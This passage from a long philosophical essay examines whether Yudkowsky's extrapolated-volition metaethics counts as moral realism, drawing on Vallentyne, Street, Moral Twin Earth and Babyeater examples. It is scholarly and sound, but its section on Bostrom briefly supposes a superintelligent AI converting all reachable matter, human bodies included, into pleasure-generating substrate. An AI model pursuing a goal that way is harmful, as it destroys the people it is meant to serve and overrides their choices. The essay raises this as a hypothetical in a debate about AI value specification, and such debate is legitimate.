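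*Debate morality is objective* explains stance-independent reasons as reasons to care about things regardless of what you actually care about. EV provides many such reasons. The man who wants revenge on the Capulets may not actually care what revenge does to civilisations, but according to EV it can still be wrong for him to take revenge, because he would come to care after a long talk. This isn't enough for realism on Shafer-Landau's definition, which also rules out dependence on hypothetical perspectives. If the revenge is wrong only because a better-informed version of the man would reject it, its wrongness still depends on a hypothetical perspective.

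It also matters that the definition is about *standards*. A realist can believe that we should give guests food they enjoy, and therefore that whether we should serve liquorice depends on whether the guests like it. Their attitudes are then part of the circumstances to which the standard applies, but don't make it the correct standard.

Some philosophers think this definition is too strict. It seems to exclude Railton's advisor theory, although he called one of his 1986 papers *Moral Realism*. One can reasonably reply that a philosopher's choice of title doesn't settle what "moral realism" means. But no neutral authority can settle it either, so it is more useful to ask exactly how EV makes moral truths depend on attitudes.

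### Three ways of depending on attitudes

A truth can depend on what people think or want in at least three ways, and discussions of EV often conflate them.

- *Reference-fixing.* Attitudes can determine what a word refers to. British surveyors chose which mountain to call "Mount Everest". If they had given the name to a hill in Kent, the sentence "Mount Everest is over 8,000 metres high" would have been false, but their choice had no effect on the height of the mountain.
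- *Truth-making.* Attitudes can be what makes a claim true. A hat is fashionable because the right people favour it, and there is no further fact about fashionableness that these people might have missed.
- *Covariation.* The truth of a claim can change when attitudes change. If the guests stop liking liquorice, it is no longer a good idea to serve it.

The correctness of a standard can covary with attitudes even if the attitudes don't make it correct, as the guests and their liquorice illustrate. Attitudes can also make a standard correct without any covariation. Suppose that being good consists in having the approval of a God who approves of kindness in every possible situation. Kindness would then be good in every possible situation, but it would still be good *because* God approves of it.

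So the murder pill doesn't settle whether EV is stance-independent. EV gives the right answer about the pill because "right" is rigid, so what is right doesn't vary with the states of mind we imagine the speaker having. EV does explicitly involve reference-fixing, since the speaker's mind selects the function. The remaining dispute is about truth-making, or whether the speaker's mind also makes moral claims true.

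### The case that our minds only fix the reference

In *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, Yudkowsky distinguishes what causes us to save babies from what makes saving them right, and he counts human attitudes only among the causes.

Another participant in that discussion illustrates the idea with a formal proof that 2 + 2 = 4. To write the proof down, you have to put two symbols next to two other symbols, but the proof doesn't mention this, and its conclusion doesn't depend on it. Likewise, programmers who built an AI to act morally would have to look at their own brains to decide what to put into it, but their program wouldn't need to refer to human beings. It would check whether people were suffering, whether they had been deceived, and so on.

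Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, gives the most careful argument for a conclusion of this kind. He is discussing "response-dependent" theories, which identify wrongness with a disposition to produce some response, such as disapproval, in certain beings under certain conditions. He argues that if a theory fixes these beings and conditions rigidly, it is a form of objectivism, whatever its defenders call it. We can apply his reasoning to EV as follows:

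1. Let *a* be the speaker's actual mind. EV calls an act wrong if *a*, suitably extrapolated, would reject it.
2. Extrapolated *a* rejects acts because of features that the acts have, such as causing pain for fun or breaking a promise for profit. (If it rejected acts at random, wrongness would have nothing to do with the acts.)
3. We can join all these features with "or" to form one large feature, *W*. An act has *W* if it causes pain for fun, or breaks a promise for profit, and so on.
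4. The responses of *a* are fixed, so they don't change when we imagine other situations. In every possible situation, an act is wrong if and only if it has *W*.
5. If two features necessarily go together, they are the same feature.
6. So wrongness is *W*, and *W* is a feature of acts that has nothing to do with anybody's responses.

Vallentyne compares this to a theory of the word "water". Suppose we use the word for whatever chemical structure is actually found in the clear liquid that we drink and flows in rivers. Our drinking habits help pick out H2O, but being H2O doesn't involve being drunk by anyone. On a planet where people drank something else, that liquid would not be water. Moral theories that are rigid in the same way use our responses to pick out a feature of acts, and torture would still have this feature in a world where everybody approved of it. Vallentyne concludes that the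 response-dependence of such theories concerns what our words mean, not what wrongness is. He thinks these theories may pick out the sort of objective property that realists believe in.

Vallentyne states what the argument assumes. The fifth step assumes, as Jackson does in his argument from supervenience, that two features are the same if nothing could have either without the other. If features instead have parts arranged in an order, then being green and heavy differs from being heavy and green, and the argument fails. The third step assumes that any list of features joined by "or" is itself a feature. Vallentyne admits that some philosophers would not count, say, "has a mass of two kilograms or a speed of twenty kilometres per hour" as a feature.

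He also concedes that when a theory of this kind is tied to the speaker, "wrong" works like "I" or "now", and different speakers may use it for different features. There is then an objective feature for each speaker, but no single feature of wrongness for all of them. This concession applies directly to EV. One could avoid the variation between speakers by letting some original use of the word fix its reference for everyone, as Kripke suggests for "water", but Arbital instead fixes the reference for each person at each moment.

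### The case that our minds make moral claims true

Vallentyne's argument works equally well for matters of taste, which is a problem for it. Suppose that Rosa uses "tasty" rigidly for whatever actually pleases her palate, and that she likes liquorice. By the same six steps, tastiness in Rosa's sense is a chemical feature of food. Liquorice would still be tasty if she came to hate it, or if nobody had ever had a tongue. Vallentyne could accept this, since he says that his reasoning extends to functional theories of anything. But people who think that taste is subjective already accept that liquorice has a chemical composition. They think this composition is tasty only because people like Rosa enjoy it, and using the word rigidly doesn't affect that claim.

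Water also differs from *W* in that the molecules in rivers have a common structure, which explains why water is clear and drinkable, and which they would have had even if nobody had been interested. The items on *W*'s list may have nothing in common except that *a*, once extrapolated, would reject them all. If so, they belong together only from the point of view of minds like *a*, and *a* does more than point to a feature that was already distinctive.

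A good test for truth-making is whether the extrapolated speaker could be wrong about what is right. A stance-independent realist must allow for this, at least in principle. Perfect information and endless reflection might provide excellent evidence about what is right, but if moral standards don't depend on any point of view, a person who had both could still miss them. EV rules this out because "right" refers to the result of the completed extrapolation, though the actual speaker can still make moral mistakes.

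Defenders of EV could answer that the same is true of arithmetic. Somebody who adds up a column of figures without error can't get the wrong total, and nobody concludes that sums depend on a point of view. Vallentyne gives the simpler example of a perfect detector of squares. A thing is square if and only if the detector would register it as square, but the detector doesn't make it square.

These examples support EV less than they seem to. We know which detectors are perfect because we already know what a square is, and we know what counts as an error in addition because we have rules for adding. If EV similarly defined the improvements as whatever would make the speaker better at detecting rightness, it would not explain what rightness is, and a follower of Moore could accept it. EV is informative because it describes the improvements without mentioning rightness, as more knowledge, more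 arguments and more self-understanding. But to distinguish valid arguments from brain-hacking, Arbital uses a standard that the speaker would endorse. That standard again depends on the speaker's own attitudes, rather than on rules like those of arithmetic.

### A similar theory that its author calls anti-realist

Street's own theory has much the same structure as EV. In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), she begins with everything a person takes to be a reason for doing something. A further judgement about that person's reasons is true, on her view, if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgements. The standards of scrutiny come from what it takes to value anything at all. If you say you have a conclusive reason to get to Rome at once and know you can't get there without buying a ticket, but insist you have no reason whatsoever to buy one, you haven't really judged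 that you have a reason to go.

Street accepts that very strange people could pass this kind of scrutiny. A perfectly consistent Caligula who cared only about making other people suffer would have reason to torture them, and he wouldn't be overlooking anything. She calls her theory anti-realist because, on her view, nothing is valuable or a reason except from the standpoint of someone who already values something.

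EV is about rightness, where Street's theory is about reasons, and it starts from the speaker's attitudes, where hers starts from the agent's. In EV's sense of "wrong", we can therefore call Caligula's tortures wrong without knowing anything about his values. EV also fixes the reference of "right" rigidly, but this last difference probably isn't enough to turn an anti-realist theory into a realist one. Street could add the word "actual" to her definition, so that a person's reasons depended on the attitudes they actually have, even when we imagine them with others. She would then give different answers about some imagined cases, but her view of where reasons come from would be the same.

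Her 2006 paper contains a test that covers naturalist theories like EV. She grants that a naturalist may identify evaluative facts with natural facts, but to be a realist in her sense, the naturalist must also hold that *which* natural facts they are doesn't depend on our evaluative attitudes. Logical functions aren't exactly natural facts, but we can apply the same test to them. One function favours happiness and freedom, another favours paperclips, and both exist in whatever way functions do. According to EV, one of them is rightness because the speaker's mind extrapolates to it, so EV fails the test.

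EV also has the main advantage that Street claims for anti-realism. She argues that if evaluative truths were independent of our attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence for natural selection to have given us attitudes that match them. If the truths come from our attitudes, the match is not a coincidence. Defenders of EV use the same explanation against non-naturalists, so they can't easily claim that evaluative truths are independent of our attitudes in a way that would make the match a coincidence again.

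A defender might reply that the critic's question, "Why is *this* function rightness?", is two questions. One is about language, and the answer to it refers to the speaker's mind. The other is the moral question of why we should be guided by happiness and freedom instead of paperclips, and the answer to that refers to what happens to people. On this view, there is nothing further to ask. This position is coherent and shows that EV doesn't commit anyone to saying that babies matter because we care about them. However, Shafer-Landau and Street both think there *is* a further question, about what makes a moral standard correct, and a defender of EV can answer it only by referring to a hypothetical point of view. EV therefore doesn't seem to be realist on the stronger definition.

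### Bostrom's two instructions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws a practical distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014) that raises the same issue. He compares building an extremely capable AI to carry out humanity's CEV with building it to do whatever is morally right, which the AI would have to find out for itself. He says one advantage of the second instruction is that the AI would do the right thing even if humanity's extrapolated volition favoured something morally abhorrent.

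A disadvantage is that we might hate the result. If morality requires us to produce as much pleasure as possible, the AI might convert all the matter it could reach, including our bodies, into whatever generates pleasure most efficiently. Bostrom suggests that even people who accepted this moral theory might prefer to keep the Milky Way for human beings and devote the other hundred billion or so galaxies to pleasure.

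EV ties "right" to the speaker's extrapolated volition, which may differ from humanity's. So EV doesn't make "Do what humanity's extrapolated volition favours" the same instruction as "Do what is right", which would leave nothing to compare. But it does imply that "Do what *my* extrapolated volition favours" is the same instruction as "Do what is right", at least when I say it.

Suppose one of Bostrom's reluctant hedonists has heard every argument and knows every relevant fact. She thinks it would be right to give up the Milky Way, but she still wants to keep it. If her extrapolated decision-making favours keeping it, EV implies that keeping it is right and her considered moral opinion is wrong. This result seems wrong, because she doesn't appear to be confused about anything, and many people have smaller conflicts of this kind every day.

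EV could avoid the problem by extrapolating only the part of her decision-making that deals with moral questions. That fits some of what Yudkowsky says. He often describes "right" as naming a question the speaker is asking, and not everything people want is an answer to that question. But a defender would then have to identify the moral part of the mind without relying on the word "right", and Arbital's definition refers only to "our current decision-making process".

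Bostrom also proposes a fallback for the AI that tries to do what is right. If it concludes that there are probably no suitable non-relative moral truths, it could carry out CEV instead, or shut itself down. Falling back on CEV makes sense only if humanity could have a coherent extrapolated volition without such truths. It would be pointless if the existence of a definite extrapolation implied moral realism.

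### Yudkowsky's changing labels

Yudkowsky's descriptions of his own view appear to contradict each other. His 2008 essays include a dialogue between Obert, who thinks morality is objective, and Subhan, who thinks it is a matter of preference. Yudkowsky warns readers that neither character speaks for him. A commenter on *Against asking if AIs are conscious* mentions this warning and says he once started reading the whole series to learn what Yudkowsky thinks about morality, gave up partway, and still doesn't know.

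| Date | How Yudkowsky classified his view | What he meant by "moral realism" |
|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | Cognitivist; he avoided "realist" as ambiguous | Either that moral statements have truth values, or that a "transcendent ineffable stuff" compels all agents |
| 2013 | "a moral cognitivist but not a moral realist" | That some facts would motivate any mind that knew them |
| Arbital, probably about 2015–2017 | Cognitivist and realist | That there is a fact of the matter "out there" about how right something is |

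The comment, from about 2010, responds to *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, which complains that many philosophers who call themselves realists make the same predictions as anti-realists, and that people now use the word "realism" to give their moral opinions authority. Yudkowsky partly agreed about the word. He wanted to keep the claim that moral questions are well-formed and have true answers, and "cognitivism" expressed that claim without suggesting anything else.

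Yudkowsky made the 2013 statement while arguing with the philosopher David Pearce about whether a perfectly rational agent would have to care about the suffering of cows. He used "realism" to mean Pearce's view, which he had once held himself. He added that if being right required a power to motivate every mind, he would have to be an error theorist, since nothing has such a power. He decided instead that being right doesn't require it. Another participant pointed out that this position is realist by the standard minimal definition, because it accepts cognitivism and rejects error theory.

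His definition of moral realism had changed by the time of the Arbital entry, but his theory was much the same. In 2013 he said that his moral beliefs are true or false because of a combination of physical facts and a logical function, and that a paperclip maximiser could know everything about this function without being moved by it. Both claims are also in the Arbital entry. His view at both times was therefore realist by Arbital's definition but not by his 2013 definition.

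There may have been a smaller change in emphasis. Arbital stresses the link between the function and "your actual mindstate" more than the older discussion does, and describes this link as part of the meaning of talk about what we should do. But Yudkowsky already relied on the link in his 2008 reply to Toby Ord about Mary, so he probably didn't change his mind.

These shifts in terminology make it difficult to learn much from appeals to expert opinion. Ord, quoted in the older discussion, cites a survey in which 56.3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 27.7% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism, but the survey question didn't define the terms. The realists would presumably disagree about whether EV is a version of realism or anti-realism.

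### The dispute in 2025

The comments on *Against asking if AIs are conscious* contain an example of this confusion. The post argues that questions about whether an AI is conscious are badly formed, and says in passing that moral realism is false. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky, the "most prototypical LessWrong user", is a moral realist, and that people miss this because they have read his old essays and not Arbital. Another commenter answered that calling him a realist is "deeply, deeply misleading", since most philosophers would classify his theory as a form of subjectivism.

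The first commenter gave three reasons for calling Yudkowsky's theory realist. Yudkowsky calls it cognitivist, he doesn't think that all moral statements are false, and he compares it to Jackson's moral functionalism, which the commenter considers an uncontroversial example of realism. The first two reasons form the valid argument from the beginning of this section, which establishes minimal realism. The third is weak, because an error theorist can accept moral functionalism.

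This commenter also thought that EV can't be subjectivist, because it allows people to be mistaken about ethics. But the possibility of error rules out only the crudest subjectivism, on which whatever I now approve of is right. Lewis called his own theory subjective, yet it allows people to be wrong about what they would value under ideal conditions.

The critic then conceded that EV might be "minimal moral realism" but denied that it is "robust moral realism". After that concession there was little left for the two of them to disagree about except the word. (A third participant objected that CEV is relativism at the level of the group, but the theory in dispute was EV.)

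The post has a more substantial disagreement with EV about "moral patients", beings whose interests matter morally. According to the post, if you had a settled opinion on every purely moral question, there would be a fact about whether a given AI is a moral patient for you, namely whether you would consider it morally relevant if you knew everything about it. EV's defenders could accept this. But the post argues that nobody has such a complete set of opinions. Someone who studied an alien kind of mind might develop new concepts, and with them new moral intuitions that weren't "inside you all along". In that case, the person would not be discovering what their word "wrong" had referred to before they began. If the post is right, EV doesn't supply a true answer to whether we may delete such an AI, and so falls short of even minimal realism on this question.

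## Relativism and disagreement between minds

According to Arbital, what "right" refers to is fixed separately "for each person at a single moment in time". The same entry describes the function as starting from "everything we currently value", without explaining who "we" are. This matters when two people disagree, because if your mind determines what you mean by "right" and mine determines what I mean, you might call an act right and I might call it wrong without contradicting each other.

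### Three readings of "we"

There are at least three ways to read the theory:

- On the *speaker reading*, "right" refers to the result of extrapolating whoever is speaking. This fits Arbital's definition best.
- On the *humanity reading*, it refers to the result of extrapolating everybody and combining the results, as CEV is supposed to do.
- On the *shared-function reading*, there is one function that human minds carry out imperfectly, much as schoolchildren all do addition with occasional mistakes, and "right" refers to that function whoever is speaking. This fits the comparison with counting apples, since two people who count the same apples are applying the same function.

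Suppose Greta says it is wrong to eat cows and Tom says it isn't, though they agree about how cows live and die. Suppose also that Greta's extrapolated decision-making would reject eating cows, Tom's would allow it, and humanity's combined volition would reject it.

| Reading | Greta: "It's wrong" | Tom: "It isn't wrong" | Do they contradict each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | True | True | No |
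| Humanity | True | False | Yes |
| Shared function | Depends on the function | The opposite of Greta's | Yes |

On the speaker reading, Greta and Tom are both right but are talking about different things, like two people on the telephone when one says "It's raining" in Oslo and the other says "It isn't raining" in Rome.

On the humanity reading, Greta and Tom are talking about the same thing, but Tom is wrong and couldn't discover this by learning anything about cows, ethics or himself. This conflicts with Arbital's claim that you can find out what is right by having an AI extrapolate your own mind. The truth of everyone's moral statements also depends on what the rest of humanity is like. If humanity's volitions didn't cohere about cows, Greta's statement wouldn't be true, however settled her own view was.

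On the shared-function reading, they are also talking about the same thing, but this reading doesn't fit the example well. If there is one function and their extrapolated minds give opposite verdicts, at least one of those minds still carries it out incorrectly after every improvement. EV has no further test to identify which. The reading therefore works only if people's extrapolations agree.

Suppose instead that Tom would reject eating cows if he knew more. His statement is then false on the speaker reading as well. But strictly speaking, he and Greta mean the same thing by "wrong" only if their extrapolations agree about every possible act, because two functions that ever give different outputs are different functions. If their extrapolations agree about cows but not about breaking promises, Tom and Greta mean slightly different things by "wrong", although Tom is still mistaken about cows.

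The speaker reading has the odd consequence that Greta and Tom can't tell whether they disagree. Even if they argued for hours, whether they were contradicting each other would depend on the results of two extrapolations that nobody can carry out. A defender could say that people find out by arguing. This is reasonable as a policy, since they will have learned something if Tom changes his mind. But it would be surprising if people had to finish arguing to know whether they disagreed.

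The words "at a single moment" raise the same problem within one life. If Tom gives up beef at forty because of facts and arguments that would also have persuaded him at twenty, his younger self was mistaken. If he gives it up because age has made him gentler, a change that no extrapolation of his younger self would have included, "wrong" now refers to something different when he uses it, as it would if he had taken the murder pill. He can still say that eating beef at twenty was wrong, but not that his claim at the time that it wasn't wrong was false.

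### The Babyeaters

Yudkowsky's best-known example of two minds with different values comes from his short novel *Three Worlds Collide* (2009). The Babyeaters are intelligent aliens who have far more children than they can raise. They eat most of these children, who can think and suffer, and regard doing so as central to what is good.

In the comments on *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, Yudkowsky denies that humans and Babyeaters have different opinions about morality. He says the translation software was wrong to render the Babyeaters' word as "morality". With a better translation, the two species would agree about what is moral and what is "babyeating". They would also agree on the physical fact that humans find one set of considerations compelling and Babyeaters another. They might still go to war, but not because either was mistaken about a fact.

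Another participant replied that one could say this about any two languages. Suppose that English speakers think morality is about protecting freedom, and Spanish speakers restrict freedom for the sake of family duty. *Ética* obviously means "ethics", but by the same reasoning it would mean something like "familydutyhonoring", and the Spaniards would agree with us about ethics if we could get past the translation problem. The participant added that the argument doesn't need two languages. A defender of slavery could say that morality is about the proper relationship between races, that abolitionists are talking about "abolitionism", and that the two sides therefore have no moral disagreement.

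The reply shows that Yudkowsky needs a standard for telling a bad translation from a real disagreement. EV's standard is whether the two parties' extrapolations would agree. Spaniards and English speakers care about both freedom and family, and more knowledge and argument might well lead them to agree. Many defenders of slavery relied on false beliefs about the people they enslaved, or on selfish motives they would have been ashamed of had they seen them clearly. Where extrapolation would have changed their minds, the abolitionists really disagreed with them and were right.

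The standard gives a much worse result if some slaveholder would still have favoured slavery after every improvement. Like Victor, who said something true when he called it right to let strangers drown, the slaveholder would have said something true when he called slavery right, and an abolitionist who answered "No, it's wrong" would have been talking about something else.

Yudkowsky thinks such people are rare. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), he argues that a complex mechanism that needs many genes can't evolve unless each of those genes is already nearly universal, since otherwise the genes would hardly ever occur together. Humans therefore share basic mental machinery that they don't share with Babyeaters. This is a good reason to expect more agreement among humans than between humans and aliens, but a weaker reason to expect complete agreement, because the same machinery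 can learn different things in different places, just as humans all have the ability to learn a language but speak thousands of different ones.

Two other examples from the discussion concern the word "should". Suppose a human tells the Babyeaters "We should sign a treaty banning antimatter weapons". If the sentence is about human morality, it is unclear why they would care. And if one murderer says to another "We should dump the body in the river", he seems to be giving advice rather than making a false moral claim. One participant answered that humans would sign the treaty because it is right and Babyeaters because it serves babyeating. This explains why both would sign, but not what the sentence meant. The simplest explanation is that "should" often means only what would serve the goals at hand, and that EV covers just its moral use.

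### The charge of relativism

A critic in the same discussion called Yudkowsky's view relativism because it identifies morality by referring to particular agents, namely humans. Humans and Babyeaters prefer different things, which raises the question of why we should act on our own preferences rather than theirs. The critic thought the correct answer was "because that's what we prefer". People dislike this answer, perhaps because it seems to imply that human cultures with different values may impose them on each other.

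Yudkowsky agreed that this would be relativism but denied that it was his answer. His own answer was that children should live and be happy, which doesn't mention humans. He thinks human psychology is one cause of our saving babies but not a reason to save them. If it were a reason, he would have to say that eating babies would be right if we wanted to.

EV avoids one form of relativism, on which the rightness of an act depends on the values of the person who does it. It doesn't imply that Babyeaters ought to eat babies. When a human says that eating babies is wrong, the statement applies to babies everywhere, including those on the Babyeaters' planet, and it would remain true if humans changed.

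This doesn't answer relativism about the *speaker*, on which the truth of a moral sentence depends on who says it. A person in Oslo who says "It's raining" doesn't mention Oslo or herself, and if someone asks why it's raining, she will talk about clouds. But whether her sentence is true still depends on where she is. Likewise, a Babyeater can defend eating babies without mentioning Babyeaters, and according to speaker relativism, what it says is true in its own language. Another participant made nearly this point when he told Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky says "morality" where other relativists would say "the morality that humans in fact have". He thought Yudkowsky differs from them mainly in being more optimistic that almost all humans have the same morality.

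Somebody suggested making the relativity explicit with labels, so that we would ask whether stealing from the rich is something "I-should" do or something "Americans-should" do. Yudkowsky objected that "morality" would then cover every possible set of goals. Most of these would concern things like paperclips and cheesecake, and few would concern happiness or freedom, which isn't what people talk about when they talk about morality. He is right about that, but we could use the labels and still reserve "morality" for goals that resemble ours, while admitting that Greta's morality and Tom's might differ.

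The worry that cultures will impose their values on each other is less serious. Whether we may force our values on people who don't share them is itself a moral question, and most people's extrapolated volitions would presumably give some weight to letting others live as they choose. Relativism doesn't guarantee tolerance either, since a relativist may belong to a culture that values conquest.

### Moral Twin Earth

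Philosophers have discussed the same problem for decades with a different example. Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. When someone on Earth says "Water is H2O" and someone on Twin Earth says "Water isn't H2O", most philosophers don't think the two speakers disagree, because one is talking about H2O and the other about XYZ.

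Horgan and Timmons adapted the example as an objection to naturalist forms of moral realism, particularly Richard Boyd's. Boyd thinks that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates how people use it. According to *moral twin earth* (2011), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, this might mean that if the maximising of happiness is what regulates our practices of praise, then "right" refers to maximising happiness. The objection goes as follows:

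1. On Earth, a property that concerns consequences, such as maximising happiness, regulates the use of "right".
2. The people of Moral Twin Earth use their word "right" in the same practical way. They think about what is right when they have to decide something, they usually do it, and they criticise those who don't. But the property that regulates their word is conformity to certain duties. (Horgan and Timmons suggest that this is because they feel guilt more readily than we do, and sympathy less readily.)
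3. If Boyd is correct, the two words refer to different properties.
4. In that case, an Earthling who says that it is right to punish one innocent person to prevent a riot doesn't contradict a Twin Earthling who says that it is wrong.
5. But they do seem to disagree about what is right.
6. So Boyd's theory is mistaken.

Naturalists like Boyd hoped to make ethics as objective as science. Horgan and Timmons argue that their naturalism leads to a kind of relativism instead, because Earth and Moral Twin Earth each have their own moral facts, and people on one planet can't criticise the other's without changing the subject.

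In *Analytical moral functionalism meets moral twin earth* (2009), Horgan and Timmons used Moral Twin Earth against Jackson's functionalism. The two planets' words for rightness play very similar roles, but those roles include input clauses, which link moral words to particular kinds of act, and these clauses differ between the planets. Suppose that reflection on Earth would end in a mature morality based on consequences, and reflection on Moral Twin Earth in one based on duties. Different properties would then fill the two rightness roles. By Jackson's theory, the planets would be separate moral communities whose disputes about punishment are merely verbal, although they still sound like disagreements.

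Jackson responded in the same volume, in *Replies to My Critics*, and his later chapter with Pettit develops a reply that applies to this case. Jackson and Pettit agree that people need shared meanings to disagree about more than words. English speakers can disagree with Croatian speakers about what is *moralno dobro*, or morally good, though few of them have intended to mean the same thing by the two phrases. They can disagree because they accept enough of the same clauses. Jackson and Pettit compare this to a disagreement about which substances are poisonous, which is possible only if people agree about what it takes to be poisonous.

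They also think that any theory of moral language must allow for some merely verbal disputes. Even a follower of Moore would have to show that Croatian speakers refer to the same irreducible property as English speakers.

This seems right, so functionalists can treat many disputes between the planets as genuine, since both planets presumably condemn killing for fun. But Horgan and Timmons can restrict their example to the questions where the two mature moralities differ. Even if some moral disputes are verbal on any theory, it doesn't follow that these are.

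### Do our intuitions about the case matter?

The argument relies on its fifth step, which reports an intuition. Dowell (2014) argues in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* that such intuitions are no evidence of what moral words mean. Speakers' reactions are usually good evidence about meaning because knowing a language includes knowing how to apply its words. Putnam's example relies on this knowledge, since we judge whether *our* word "water" applies to XYZ. In Moral Twin Earth, we judge whether a word in a language that nobody speaks means the same as one of ours. Being fluent in English doesn't qualify anyone to judge that, just as it doesn't qualify them to say what a Croatian word means.

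We can partly avoid Dowell's objection by asking whether we would say, in English, "They believe that punishing him is wrong", instead of asking what the Twin Earth word means. English speakers do know how to use "believe" and "wrong", and many would probably say this. But people also report foreign beliefs loosely, so the evidence isn't strong.

Other critics accept the intuition but recommend that realists deny, despite it, that the two planets disagree. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) examines this reply, which Yudkowsky also gives about the Babyeaters. Jorn Sonderholm has tried to show that the intuitions are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defend them against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

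Experiments have also examined whether non-philosophers believe in objective moral truths. Early studies seemed to show that most do, but the National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010) describes later research that repeatedly found more mixed results.

In one of these experiments, students read about acts such as a man stabbing a passer-by to test his new knife. They then learned that a classmate and another individual disagreed about whether the act was wrong. Depending on the student's group, the other individual was a person from the same culture, a member of an isolated warrior tribe, or an extraterrestrial whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong. The average rating was about 5.4 for the person from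 the same culture, 4.4 for the tribe member and 3.2 for the extraterrestrial.

So the less alike the two minds were, the less willing the students were to say that somebody must be mistaken. This fits what EV implies about Babyeaters and paperclip maximisers, but it doesn't directly test Moral Twin Earth, whose inhabitants are much more like us than the pentagon-lovers are.

Khoo and Knobe, in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Semantics* (2018), asked separately whether the speakers in such cases disagree and whether at least one of them must have said something incorrect. They found cases where people tended to say that the speakers disagree but that neither has to be incorrect. If this is right, the apparent disagreement between the two planets doesn't show that their statements contradict each other, so the final step of Horgan and Timmons's argument doesn't follow.

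Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, tried to correct for problems with earlier experiments and found that most of their participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. These results show that philosophers can't take the objectivist intuition for granted, but they don't show that ordinary people are right about morality.

### Moral Twin Earth and EV

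*Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* lists dispositional theories of value, which are close relatives of EV, among the views the example threatens. But we have to change the example before it threatens EV, because Horgan and Timmons describe what regulates people's *present* use of "right", and EV treats present use only as a starting point. If the Twin Earthlings would change their minds after hearing our arguments, or we would after hearing theirs, EV can count the dispute as genuine, with somebody mistaken.

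We therefore have to assume that the difference would survive every improvement on both planets. EV then implies that people on the two planets mean different things by "right", on both the speaker reading and the shared-function reading. The humanity reading doesn't avoid this, because Twin Earthlings aren't part of humanity. We could extend it to include all intelligent beings, but then a large enough population of Babyeaters could affect whether it is right to eat babies.

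A defender of EV can still explain why people from the two planets seem to disagree. C. L. Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two friends choosing a restaurant may agree on all the facts about the options and still disagree about where to go, because one wants music and the other wants quiet. People from the two planets would disagree in this way if they had to run a prison together. Since people use "right" and "wrong" to settle what to do, we would naturally hear a conflict between "Punish him, it's right" and "Don't, it's wrong" even if both statements were true.

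I think this is a good explanation of our reaction to Babyeaters, and a reasonable one for Twin Earthlings. It is less satisfying for Greta and Tom. They think they are arguing about whether something is true, but if their extrapolations differ, EV implies they are really negotiating.

### What agreement would show

If everyone's extrapolated volitions agreed about everything, the three readings would always give the same verdicts. Every moral dispute between humans would then have a correct answer, and one side would be mistaken by its own standards as well as by the other side's. If the volitions agreed only on some questions, the same would be true for those questions.

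Agreement wouldn't show that moral truths are stance-independent, because a common ancestry could explain it, just as our ancestors' need for energy explains why nearly everyone likes sugar. It also wouldn't show that the Babyeaters had overlooked something.

Agreement within CEV might not even show that people mean the same thing by "right". CEV includes the condition that people "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky explains that CEV shouldn't extrapolate the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell, since people influence one another and may become nicer as a result. Arbital's three directions of extrapolation for an individual omit this condition. So Greta and Tom might agree if they were extrapolated in each other's company but disagree if extrapolated separately, and on the speaker reading, the separate results apparently determine what each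 of them means.

Agreement matters far more to Michael Smith, who thinks there are no moral reasons unless all fully rational people would converge. He is hopeful that they would, partly because moral argument has already produced so much agreement. People once disagreed bitterly about slavery and women's rights, and in many places they no longer do. But the history of human argument is weak evidence about rational agents in general. If a Babyeater could be fully rational and remain unmoved, then on Smith's view we would have no moral reason to save the babies.

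EV has no such requirement, so the mere possibility of Babyeaters doesn't threaten it. Smith's way of avoiding relativism risks implying that nothing is right or wrong. EV (on the speaker reading) avoids this risk by accepting a kind of relativism.

### If humanity wants nothing coherent

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper on CEV doesn't assume that people's volitions would converge. When readers asked how the procedure makes volitions cohere, he answered that it doesn't force them to, and that humanity may turn out not to want anything in the relevant sense. The programmers may then try a few other reasonable definitions of "want", though he suggests that they vary only how far to extrapolate and which of two orders to do it in. If that fails too, the system must give up.

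He does expect some coherence, because many disagreements depend on factual mistakes, poor solutions to problems, or impulses that people wish they didn't have. He also suggests that goodwill adds up while hatred cancels out. Two peoples who hate each other want incompatible things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes support each other.

The last argument works only when the hatreds are about equally strong. If a large majority hates a small minority, the majority's wishes still reinforce one another. The 2004 paper has its own version of the "selfish bastards" problem, in which only 20% of people would care about niceness after extrapolation. The other 80% might permit the torture of artificial minds and even vote to exclude the 20% from later decisions. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility".

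This case is a problem for the humanity reading, which seems to imply that the 20% are mistaken if they call the torture wrong, since humanity's combined volition allows it. On the speaker reading, they are right. Yudkowsky's remarks favour the speaker reading here, because he says that a CEV would have "no moral authority" and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it.

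One of Yudkowsky's readers was uncomfortable that a majority could overrule rights that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. Yudkowsky replied that the AI can learn about such rights only from people who believe in them, because they aren't recorded anywhere else. This is a reasonable answer to where an AI should look, but it leaves open whether two people who would still believe in different rights after any amount of reflection are disagreeing about the same thing.

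## The different theses called moral internalism

A Babyeater could learn everything humans believe about right and wrong without wanting to act on any of it. Yudkowsky thinks the possibility of such minds refutes "moral internalism", which is why Arbital labels EV externalist. But philosophers use "internalism" for several claims about morality and motivation, and a counterexample to one of them may not be a counterexample to the others.

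### Four claims

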